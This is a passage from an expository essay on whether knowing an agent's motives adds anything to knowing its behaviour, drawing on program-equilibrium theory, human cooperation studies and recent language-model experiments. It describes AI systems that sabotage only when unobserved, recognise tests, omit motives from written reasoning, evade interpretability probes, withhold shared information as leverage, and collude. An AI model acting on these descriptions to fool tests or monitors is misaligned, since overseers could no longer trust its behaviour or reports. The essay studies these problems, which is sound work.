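The argument is compatible with motives being real. In 2008, Gul and Pesendorfer came closer to denying that they are, by arguing that economists should test theories only against people's choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists study old pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, a claim that a helper wants approval can be about the helper's state of mind even if all the evidence for it comes from the helper's conduct. One can accept both this reply and the argument from complete knowledge, because a motive can be real even if knowing it would not improve any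 prediction.

### What a clean record leaves out

Step 3 is hard to satisfy. Most inspectors have seen an agent in a limited number of cases and must guess how it will behave in others. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that thinks there is an even chance that its new AI coding assistant is malicious. The company runs 1,000 tests and will use the assistant only if it passes them all.

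Suppose an assistant is as likely to be malicious as not, and that a malicious one would sabotage each task with a probability of 1%, whether or not the task is a test. A malicious assistant would then have about a 0.004% chance (0.99^1,000) of passing 1,000 tests, so a clean record reduces the odds of malice from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant can recognise tests and behaves well on them, it always passes, and a clean record leaves the odds even.

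Even simple machines can defeat tests by behaving differently while they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode during them. This can also happen without anyone intending to deceive. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues describe, researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replication, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

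The approval seeker is in the same position as the cars, so even 1,000 watched tasks would leave the manager's odds where they started.

### Watching what an agent does unwatched

The manager could try to find out what the helper does when nobody is watching, but any way of finding out involves watching the helper. If the manager asks, an approval seeker will give whatever answer wins approval. A hidden camera would show how the helper behaves when apparently alone, but only until the helper began to suspect there was a camera.

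An AI system's suspicion that it is being tested can also work in the manager's favour. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes a result by Chen and colleagues about a system that cannot distinguish tests from real tasks. With enough tests, the manager can do as well as possible, because bad systems either misbehave during testing or behave well to avoid detection.

A small calculation shows both effects. Suppose the manager secretly watches nine tasks, leaves a tenth unwatched, and dismisses the helper for any betrayal on the nine. The helper cannot tell the tasks apart and doesn't know how many it has already done, so it has to betray with the same probability *x* on each. A dismissed helper gets nothing. One that reaches the tenth task gets 1 by betraying the manager and *r* by staying loyal. On average, the helper gets

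(1 − *x*)⁹ × [*x* + (1 − *x*)*r*].

If *r* is 0, the helper does best by betraying one time in ten. It then survives the watched tasks 39% of the time, and betrays the manager on the unwatched one in about 4% of all cases. If *r* is above 0.1, the helper does best by never betraying.

The calculation applies better to software that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones than to a person, who would remember them. It fails if the helper can recognise even a few tasks as real. For example, a helper who knows when the manager will be on a plane can wait until then to betray the manager.

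Someone who has a helper's program can work out what it would do unobserved without running it. But when the helper is a person, or a program too complex to analyse, the motive may be the best available guide to how the helper acts unobserved.

### Situations nobody has met

Even perfect surveillance covers only situations that have already occurred. Suppose a manager has a recording of everything a helper has ever done, and sums it up as "helps when watched". Then a task comes up that requires the helper to give the manager bad news in person. Going by the summary, the manager would expect the helper to do the task properly, since the manager will be watching. Someone who knows that the helper is motivated by approval would expect the helper to leave out the bad news. Both descriptions fit the recording, because good work in front of other people had always won approval.

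Economists often describe behaviour with a choice function, which lists what a person picks from each set of options. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* describes finding preferences that fit already observed choices as "postdicting" rather than predicting. In Dietrich and List's alternative, a person attends to only some properties of the options, and which properties matter can vary with the context. The goal-sharer attends to whether the work gets done, while the approval seeker attends to what people will think. New options have these properties too, so the motives can help predict choices that nobody has yet observed.

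A complete policy already includes the task with the bad news, but nobody can list every situation in advance. An inspector who claims to know the whole policy must have used some rule to extend it beyond the observed cases. If the agent is a program, its code can supply that rule, which is why FairBot needs no theory of its opponent's motives. The manager has to supply the rule for the two helpers, and "wants approval" is a better one than "helps when watched".

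### Alike against some opponents

Programs can also seem alike because testers have tried too few opponents. OBot, one of eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. It defects against every one of the eight except CooperateBot, so a tester who left CooperateBot out would see OBot defect every time, just as DefectBot does.

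FairBot and JustBot act the same way against every opponent, yet an opponent that compares texts can cooperate with FairBot and exploit JustBot, as in the earlier example. Barasz and colleagues point out that no modal agent can exploit JustBot:

1. Suppose that a modal agent defects against JustBot.
2. Modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, so this one also defects against FairBot.
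3. JustBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. This is false, so a reliable system cannot prove it, and JustBot defects too.

The two programs are therefore interchangeable among modal agents, but not among opponents that compare texts.

This is consistent with the argument from complete knowledge, which concerns only what the inspected agent will do. Someone choosing an agent to act on their behalf also has to predict how others will respond to it. Suppose the manager is sending a helper to a client who will watch the whole visit. Both types would do the same work, but if the client can identify approval seekers and refuses to deal with them, the manager should send a goal-sharer. The manager then has a reason to care about the helper's motives, but only because the client cares about them.

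### Partial transparency

Most inspectors have only partial knowledge of the other player's program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief as input instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map determines which belief each opponent produces.

If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the actual opponent, the result is an ordinary open-source game. If every opponent produces the same belief, programs learn nothing about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game. Duclaux and colleagues consider a designer who chooses the map from opponents to beliefs, and so decides how much the programs learn.

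A program that receives a belief needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Under one rule, the program adds up the probabilities of all the possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least *α*, the caution parameter. A program with a caution of 0 always cooperates, and one with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it is certain that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

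Suppose DupocBot believes there is a 50% chance that its opponent is a copy of itself, a 30% chance that it is CooperateBot and a 20% chance that it is DefectBot. DupocBot would cooperate with the first two, which have a combined probability of 0.8, so it cooperates if its caution threshold is 0.8 and defects if the threshold is 0.9. If the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, the version with the lower threshold gets −1. DupocBot can therefore now be exploited, even though every proof it finds is correct.

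### Undetectable deviations

The first section mentioned a theorem about players who can always swap their program for a lookalike that takes whichever action they want. Duclaux and colleagues call such swaps undetectable deviations. If both players have them, inspection leaves the equilibrium outcomes of the original game unchanged, as long as nobody randomises. The proof is short:

1. Take any program equilibrium without randomisation, and call the resulting actions *a* for Row and *b* for Column.
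2. Row can replace its program with one that looks the same to Column and plays Row's best response to *b*.
3. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*.
4. Row would therefore get the highest payoff available against *b*. In an equilibrium no replacement pays, so *a* must already be a best response to *b*.
5. The same reasoning applies to Column, so *a* and *b* form an equilibrium of the original game.
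6. Conversely, if two actions are an equilibrium of the original game, two programs that always take those actions are a program equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Row could replace a cooperating program with a lookalike that defects, and get 3 instead of 2.

A player can change its action undetected, whichever program it submits, only if every group of programs that look alike to the opponent contains at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four groups. If the opponent can distinguish five or more, at least one group contains a single program, and a player who submits that program cannot change its action without being noticed.

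Duclaux and colleagues compare their result to Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that an extra signal can improve the best contract only if it provides information about the agent's action that the outcome does not.

Suppose helpers can wear a badge that reads "I share your goal", whatever they plan to do. If the manager trusts everyone with a badge, an approval seeker can put one on and still betray the manager on unwatched tasks. The theorem implies that the badge is no more useful to the manager than having no information, even though it describes a motive, because it doesn't limit what the wearer does.

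It would be more useful for the manager to see that a helper's decision procedure never takes account of who is watching. Such a helper might still be disloyal, but it cannot be loyal only on watched tasks, so its record on those tasks is good evidence of how it behaves on the rest. Knowing this about the helper can therefore support trust in a way the badge cannot.

The theorem assumes that players choose their programs freely and know what the opponent can see. If approval seekers haven't realised that the manager looks at badges, a badge might be a sign that its wearer shares the goal, but only until they find out. A motive that people cannot easily change may remain informative for longer.

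### Simulations with eight programs

To see how much transparency cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose from eight programs.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot |
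| OBot | Cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move |
| DupocBot | Defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection |

Players may also choose among the programs at random. Under full transparency, the equilibria then fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and each gets 2. The second is a single equilibrium in which each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot otherwise. Both players cooperate with probability 11/18 in this equilibrium, and each averages 1.5. In the third group, both players always defect and each gets 0.

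In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot at least one time in nine. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can make up the rest, but neither could support cooperation alone, because DefectBot exploits CooperateBot and OBot exploits TitForTatBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended up fully cooperative. In 955 of them, DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived, since they cooperate with each other and get the same payoff.

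They then reduced transparency in two ways. In the behavioural version, a program assigns more probability to candidates that act like its actual opponent, and in the syntactic version, to candidates with similar code. To compare the two, they measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits.

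With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. The change is abrupt because the programs' actions change only when a total crosses 0.8, although their beliefs shift gradually. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

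| Caution | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and programs that require certainty need complete information. Below these thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of behavioural transparency where they keep cycling and cooperate about a fifth of the time. Similarity of code supports cooperation at a lower threshold when caution is 0.7 or less, and similarity of conduct does so when caution is 0.8 or 0.9.

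These figures depend on a small, hand-picked set of programs. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with every program except one that it identifies by its text, the share of populations that became fully cooperative under full transparency fell from 100% to 97.5%. Some results also depend on the open question about proof lengths. If the answer is the opposite of what they assumed, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency. Under partial transparency, there is then no single threshold, because cooperation can appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and return at higher ones.

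The transparency needed for cooperation also depends on how the programs use their beliefs. In these simulations, the actual opponent has the highest probability whenever transparency is above zero. A program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would therefore always be right, and could cooperate at much lower levels of transparency. The thresholds measure how much information programs with this particular rule need, and other programs might need less.

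The small set of programs also makes deception harder than it would be in practice, because nobody can submit a new program that closely resembles DupocBot's code but defects. If players could, similar code would be much weaker evidence of how a program behaves.

Agents that can inspect each other may also cooperate at the expense of third parties. Duclaux and colleagues model collusion between AI agents as mutual cooperation in their game.

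### Seeing only a similarity score

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, gave players even less information about their opponents. Each program sees only a single number that measures how different the two programs are.

In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold. For each player, a random amount between 0 and 1 is drawn and added to the gap between the two thresholds. The player's program cooperates if the total is no higher than that player's threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, so neither total can exceed 1 and both programs always cooperate.

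Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so its program cooperates 80% of the time and the other player's program cooperates 90% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gains 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 0.3 because the other program also cooperates less, so its average payoff falls from 2 to 1.9. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, for example if both thresholds are 0.

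Cooperation works here because a player that becomes less cooperative changes the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the score is always the same, the only equilibria are those of the original game, which agrees with the theorem on undetectable deviations. With a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support every outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it to. Under some further conditions, including that copies look at least as similar as any other pair, the best equilibrium in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same payoff. The players can therefore settle on an equilibrium more easily than when they can read each other's full code.

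They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two networks took turns adapting to each other. In 26 runs without prior training, the networks generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and 26 of these runs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff across the 28 runs was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection.

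In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

Unlike in the threshold example, the experimenters set the score before the game, so a model could defect without lowering it. By ordinary game theory, each model should therefore have defected whatever the score. Many of the models instead took the score as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same choice as they did, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With these payoffs, cooperating then yields 3*b* − 1 on average and defecting yields 0, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one third. This is the reasoning of evidential decision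 theory, which causal decision theorists reject. One model, GPT 5.4 mini, defected at every score and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence.

Even someone who accepts evidential reasoning should act on the score only if it is evidence of how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to anyone's decisions. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised the score as noise, but when it was 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Anyone who can make up a high score could therefore get some of these models to cooperate and then defect against them.

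## Whether motives can be read reliably or faked

If an agent's motives affect how others treat it, the agent has a reason to fake them. In the two-helpers example, a manager who could read motives perfectly earned 1 per task. Suppose instead that the manager has a fallible test and trusts only the helpers who pass it. If a share *s* of goal-sharers pass and a share *e* of approval seekers do, and the two types are equally common, the manager earns

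½ × 2*s* − ½ × 2*e* = *s* − *e*

per task on average. A test that 95% of goal-sharers and 10% of approval seekers pass is worth 0.85. But approval seekers want the work too, and will look for ways to pass. Once 60% of them manage it, the test is worth only 0.35, and once 95% do, it is worth nothing.

### Deception and detection that evolve together

In 2001, the economist Larry Samuelson raised the problem of mimics for theories in which visible motives spread. A mimic shows the signs of wanting to cooperate and then defects, so it gets the benefits of seeming cooperative without having to cooperate. How well mimics do depends on how easily others see through them. Earlier models assumed that motives were visible to some degree, but *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, lets the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences.

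Everyone in the model has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, with a larger penalty for higher levels. People meet at random to play a game.

- Two people at the same level see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium of the game as those preferences define it.
- If the levels differ, the person at the higher level sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what she will do.

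Deception therefore always succeeds against someone less sophisticated. Heller and Mohlin deliberately made it this strong to make efficient play hard to sustain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose that moving up one level of sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1.

1. If everyone defects, mutants at the same level can enter by the secret handshake, so mutual defection is not stable.
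2. Suppose instead that everyone is at the lowest level, and prefers to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. An ordinary defector cannot exploit these people, because they see its preferences and defect too.
3. A mutant one level higher can exploit them. It makes its partners expect cooperation, defects, and gets 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 while everyone else gets about 2. Mutual cooperation is not stable either.

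For almost all payoffs of this kind, no population is stable if sophistication is cheap.

Cooperation does better in games where cheating a cooperator gains nothing. Suppose two neighbours can each work on a shared harvest or in their own garden. If both work on the harvest, each gets 4. Someone who works on it alone gets 0. Someone who gardens gets 3 if the other works on the harvest and 2 if the other gardens too. A deceiver could persuade a neighbour to work on the harvest and then garden instead, but would get 3 rather than 4. The sophistication needed to deceive is wasted here, so a population of simple people who like working together is stable. A population of gardeners is unstable because newcomers who recognise each other by a secret handshake can work on the harvest together and garden when they meet anyone else.

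The general result is that, in almost all games, a stable population must play efficiently, and efficient play can last only if nobody could gain by departing from it. Honest motives therefore survive where there is little to gain from faking them. This counts against the view that visible motives work as commitments, since people need commitments most in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can gain by cheating.

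The result also depends on equals being able to see each other's preferences. When Heller and Mohlin assumed that they cannot, every strict equilibrium became stable, including mutual defection, just as when nobody can see preferences.

Honest and deceptive people can coexist in some special cases. The 2014 version of *Coevolution of deception and preferences* describes populations in which people differ in their ability to deceive. In the 2015 version, such mixtures occur in rock-paper-scissors, and also in a contest over a resource if people's preferences depend on whom they meet. The more sophisticated people exploit the others, but they lose as much by being sophisticated as they gain. A 2012 model by Rtischev, which Heller and Mohlin summarise, has a similar mixture in which some people pay to make their commitments visible, some of their partners pay for the ability to see them, and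 others on both sides don't pay.

### Signals that honest people can better afford

According to *Cooperating to show that you care*, a signal can remain honest only if sending it brings a net benefit to honest signallers but not to dishonest ones. Begging by chicks may work this way, because a hungry chick gains more from food than a full one.

In an example with invented numbers, a helper who volunteers for an unpleasant job loses 5 points. A goal-sharer expects to gain 8 points from working with the manager afterwards, so it volunteers. An approval seeker who plans to betray the manager and leave expects to gain only 3, so it doesn't. If the gain from betrayal rises to 7, both types volunteer, and the manager can no longer tell them apart this way. The manager would then have to ask for a job that takes away between 7 and 8 points. The more a patient cheat can gain from betrayal, the harder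 it is to find a sacrifice that it won't make.

One argument for a conscience, associated with Robert Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer, is that moral emotions such as sympathy make people generous and also produce expressions that are hard to fake. But *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) points out that even if signalling is harder for defectors, evolution would favour any mutation that let them signal as easily as cooperators do. Some theorists instead expect an arms race in which observers become more sceptical as signallers become more deceptive. This could leave a population with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation.

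### Guessing what a stranger will do

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell who will cooperate. Participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and predicted each other's choices. Their predictions were better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) replicated this finding in three studies, and Manson and colleagues list earlier replications by other researchers.

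The players in the 1993 experiment could discuss the game and make non-binding promises. An observer could therefore predict their choices by noticing when someone was lying about a specific plan, or by believing people who openly said they would defect. One replication ruled out the second explanation by excluding these people, and the predictions were still better than chance. But spotting a lie about a plan is different from recognising a cooperative disposition in someone who isn't discussing the game.

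Manson and colleagues prevented promises by keeping the game secret until the players had talked. They recruited 105 students for a study of small talk and put them in groups of three strangers of the same sex. After 10 minutes of conversation, each student received $3 for each of the other two, and could keep the money or transfer it. Transfers doubled in value, so if both members of a pair transferred, each got $6. If only one transferred, that student got nothing and the other got $9. The students then guessed what the others had done, earning $1 for each right answer. Two other groups of people made the same guesses after watching videos of the conversations, and one of these groups knew about the game before watching.

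| Who guessed | Right guesses | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Players, about how another player had treated them | 109 of 206 | 108.1 |
| Players, about how the other two had treated each other | 112 of 206 | 116.5 |
| Video viewers who did not know about the game | 228 of 409 | 210.4 |
| Video viewers who knew about the game | 213 of 411 | 206.6 |

Only the viewers who did not know about the game came close to guessing significantly better than chance. Their advantage over chance came entirely from guesses about people of the opposite sex, which the researchers had not predicted. Players cooperated in 136 of 206 choices, so someone who ignored the conversations and always guessed "cooperate" would have been right much more often than the players were.

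The players seem to have based their guesses on their own behavior rather than on their partners. About 87% of their guesses about how a partner had treated them matched how they had treated that partner. They guessed after making their own choices, so some may have been justifying those choices. With their own choices held constant, players were more likely to expect cooperation from partners who scored higher on a scale of psychopathic traits such as callousness and manipulation, as one would expect if manipulative people are good at seeming pleasant.

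An earlier study by David DeSteno and colleagues suggested that four gestures reveal untrustworthiness: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. Manson and colleagues found no connection between these gestures and defection. In the earlier study, people also expected less generosity from a humanoid robot when its operators had it make the gestures, so such a signal would not be hard to fake.

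A more recent study again found that people can predict cooperation better than chance. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed students just before they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Raters around the world saw a video, a photo, a gender label or nothing, and guessed each student's first choice. They then learned what the student had done and guessed the second choice. Most of the evidence thus suggests that people can predict cooperation to some extent, but their ability varies with the setting, and casual conversation may not be enough.

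In Gauthier's argument, with the payoffs used here and a population that is half cooperative, honesty benefits cooperative people only if they are more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be deceived by a defector. If they judge both types equally well, they have to be right more than two thirds of the time, so just being better than chance is not enough.

### Cooperating without calculating

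Observers can also look at how someone makes a decision. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea behind the envelope game, that people cooperate without looking at the costs in order to seem trustworthy. In one experiment, participants could choose whether to find out exactly how much cooperating would cost. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the costs. The paper makes three main claims:

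- People are more likely to cooperate without calculating when others can observe how they decide.
- Observers trust people who cooperate in this way more than those who calculate first.
- The observers are right, because people who cooperate without calculating really are more trustworthy.

If the first claim is true, it also shows that people can adjust the signal to suit an audience. According to the third claim, the signal is still informative.

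Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated some experiments of this type in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They started with 41 social science papers based on online experiments and had 162 social scientists trade on which findings would replicate. They then repeated 26 of the studies: the 12 with the highest market prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 chosen at random. The new samples averaged 1,018 people, about three and a half times the original size. Fourteen of the 26 findings replicated. The attempt to replicate Jordan and colleagues' study failed, according to *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

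In this project, a replication failed if it found no statistically significant effect in the original direction, which could happen even if a smaller effect exists. However, the effects in the 12 failed replications averaged at most about 5% of their original size, so most of those effects seem not to exist. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one finding from each paper and warned that the result may not apply to the others, so the failure doesn't refute all three of Jordan and colleagues' claims. But Jordan and colleagues described their data as the first evidence that people use uncalculating cooperation as a signal, so the idea had little other support when one of the findings failed to replicate. The envelope game still shows that such a signal could work among people who pay attention to it, but not that people use it.

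### What AI agents write about their reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it to look for the models' motives, a source they don't have with people.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used this text to study why models fail to help when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Any copy could request a piece, and any holder could send it at no cost and still keep it. All ten were told to maximise the group's total revenue. A program that always requested, sent and submitted at the first opportunity completed about 204 tasks, which the study used as the maximum.

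The researchers then ran two more versions to distinguish unwillingness from incompetence. In one, the system made all the requests, so a low score would point to a failure to share. In the other, the system answered all the requests, so a low score would point to a failure to ask for the right pieces or hand in finished work. They also searched 8,807 private thoughts for explicit talk of withholding information or using it as leverage. The table covers four of the eight models, all from 2025.

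| Model | Thoughts with explicit defection reasoning | Share of maximum, normal version | System makes requests | System answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 39.3% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.0% | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

o3's text is consistent with its behaviour. The model was almost perfect when others' help was automatic but did badly when it had to share, and it described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. GPT-4.1-mini wrote almost nothing about withholding and did even worse. It completed few tasks even when the system answered every request, so incompetence explains much of its result. Searching its text for bad motives would not have revealed that incompetence.

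Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. One way to check is to change something that should affect the choice if the stated reason is real. When they added a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared, o3's output nearly tripled, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's rose by 1%. This is consistent with o3 having withheld information to get something in return. But o3's output also rose by 83% without a bonus when the instructions explicitly told it to send what others requested. Its output may therefore have been low partly because it misunderstood what the group's goal required.

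The version with automatic requests also measures more than willingness. In the normal version, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests and the group reached 50% of the maximum. When the system made the requests, the group reached 17%.

### Changing who is watching

Offering the bonus is one way of changing an agent's incentives to see whether its behaviour changes. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) uses this general method to separate instrumental cooperation from real concern for others. For example, if an agent helps more when future partners will find out, and nothing else has changed, at least part of its help must be instrumental. The same comparison would separate the goal-sharer from the approval seeker.

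Researchers put three models in a simulated environment where each had to pay 10 credits a round to keep running. A model shut down if its balance fell below zero. Each model chose between packages that gave itself and another model different amounts of credit, or more or less attractive tasks. In the baseline version, the other model would not learn about the choice. In the public version, future partners would see the choosing model's record. The researchers also varied how they described the other model, for instance as a continuation of the same model or as a model with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

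GPT-5.6 Sol gave others more credits and more of the attractive tasks when its choices were public, so some of its generosity depended on reputation. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 treated almost every partner generously whether or not its choices were public. It valued others' credits as much as its own and would usually let itself be shut down to keep another model running. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation in this setting was mostly not instrumental.

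This conclusion holds only if the model believed its choices in the baseline version were private. A model that sought approval and assumed someone was always watching would also behave the same in both versions. The description covered only what other models would learn, and a capable model could guess that researchers would read its answers.

The models' motives also seem unstable. Sol often agreed to shut down in exchange for 10,000 extra credits for the other model if the description called that model its "continuation", but almost never did so if an otherwise identical description called it a "fork". Perrault and Wilder take the difference as a sign of concern that depends on how close the other model seems. But if changing one word can make a motive appear or disappear, knowing the motive is of limited use for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. They note themselves that current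 models' behaviour can change dramatically with the framing of a task, though they expect future models to have more settled dispositions.

### Motives missing from the text

Perrault and Wilder also checked whether a reader of the models' reasoning would have found the same motives. They had a language model mark every response that gave reputation as a reason to cooperate, and agreed with its labels in 90% of the 50 they checked by hand. They then calculated how much of the change in behaviour came from those responses.

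Suppose, for illustration, that a model helps in 40% of private cases and 70% of public ones, a rise of 30 points. Half of the public responses mention reputation, and the model helps in 80% of these. That is 40 points above the private rate, so this half contributes 20 points to the rise. The model helps in 60% of the other half, which contributes the remaining 10 points. The responses that mention reputation therefore account for two thirds of the rise.

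For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning was available, the stated reasons accounted for most of the change in behaviour in most cases. Among the exceptions was a test in which the researchers told the models that one partner spent its spare credits on video games. GLM treated this partner differently when it assigned tasks, but its reasoning did not clearly give the video games as the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of Sol's and Fable's reasoning. Several of Sol's changes in behaviour were almost absent from its summaries. Fable's summaries were more informative but also missed some changes. The missing reasons might have been in the full reasoning.

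The models also left out facts they had been given. In a third version, the instructions said outright that the situation was an evaluation, but 46% of GLM's responses and 29% of Fable's mentioned this or otherwise treated the situation as artificial. Sol did so in 4 of 400 responses across all three versions. So a motive's absence from the text is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

### Looking inside the network

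Interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal states, the numbers it calculates between input and output. A large network has no single line of code that checks whether anyone is watching, as a short program might, so researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states. To build a probe for approval seeking, they would need examples from networks whose motives they already knew, which they could get by training some networks to seek approval and others to pursue the goal. Perrault and Wilder suggest a similar step for behavioural experiments, training models to seek a made-up currency so that researchers know what counts as a reward.

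A probe could detect a motive that the network's output never mentions. But if the approval-seeking examples used to train it mention an audience more often than the other examples do, the probe may detect mentions of an audience instead of the motive. It might also fail on a network that acquired the same motive in a different way. Perrault and Wilder regard both written reasoning and interpretability as imperfect explanations of behaviour, and recommend comparing them with what models do.

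Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false positives when the motive it detects is rare. Suppose a probe flags 90% of approval seekers and wrongly flags 5% of goal-sharers. If half of all agents are approval seekers, about 95% of the flags are correct. If only 1% are, the figure drops to about 15%.

### Training against a test

Each method reads something different, and an agent under pressure to pass could change what the method reads while keeping its motive.

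| Method | What it reads | How an agent could pass with its motive unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Words, expressions and gestures | Learn to produce the signs of a cooperative person |
| Watching for calculation | Whether an agent checks the costs, and for how long | Calculate in advance or out of sight |
| Written reasoning | Words | Leave the motive out, or write down a better one |
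| Changing who is watching | Behaviour | Behave well whenever someone might be watching |
| Probes | Internal states | Represent the motive in a form that the probe misses |

Faking a motive takes the most effort under the behavioural method, because the agent has to behave well whenever someone might be watching. That requires a lot of real work, which benefits the manager in the meantime. Writing a more acceptable reason takes almost no effort.

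If a developer penalises a network during training for writing about bad motives, training may remove the motives or only the writing. Similarly, a penalty based on a probe may remove the motives or only the probe's ability to detect them. Developers can avoid this by keeping a test out of training and using it only to check the result. But if they discard every network that fails and train another, they still select to some extent for networks whose bad motives the test misses.

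Suppose 10% of candidate networks have a bad motive, and a test catches nine in ten of these while passing all the others. Only about 1.1% of the networks that pass have the bad motive, but repeating the test won't remove them, because it cannot catch them. A second test that also catches nine in ten would reduce the share to about 0.1%, provided that bad networks that pass the first test are no more likely than other bad networks to pass the second. That condition is more plausible if one test examines a network's words and the other its behaviour than if both examine the same text. But a network that can recognise when it is being tested might fool both.

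## What AI agents do when they can read each other's strategies

The theorems about program equilibrium show that players who read each other's code can cooperate, but not that they will. In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong tested this in a tournament. Under the rules in *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, each entry was a program that received its opponent's code, had ten seconds to choose, and met every other entry once. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, and the top three all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Luck strongly affected the results, since three programs that simply cooperated got different scores. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, two programs that almost always defected ranked highest. Several entries inspected their opponents by running them, so they responded to predicted actions. One commenter advised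 against relying on Löbian cooperation, because an entry would have needed a theorem prover that could reason about its opponent's theorem prover.

### Can language models read a strategy?

It is hard to write a program that can analyse any other program, but a language model can read code much as a person does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models do this. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the answers.

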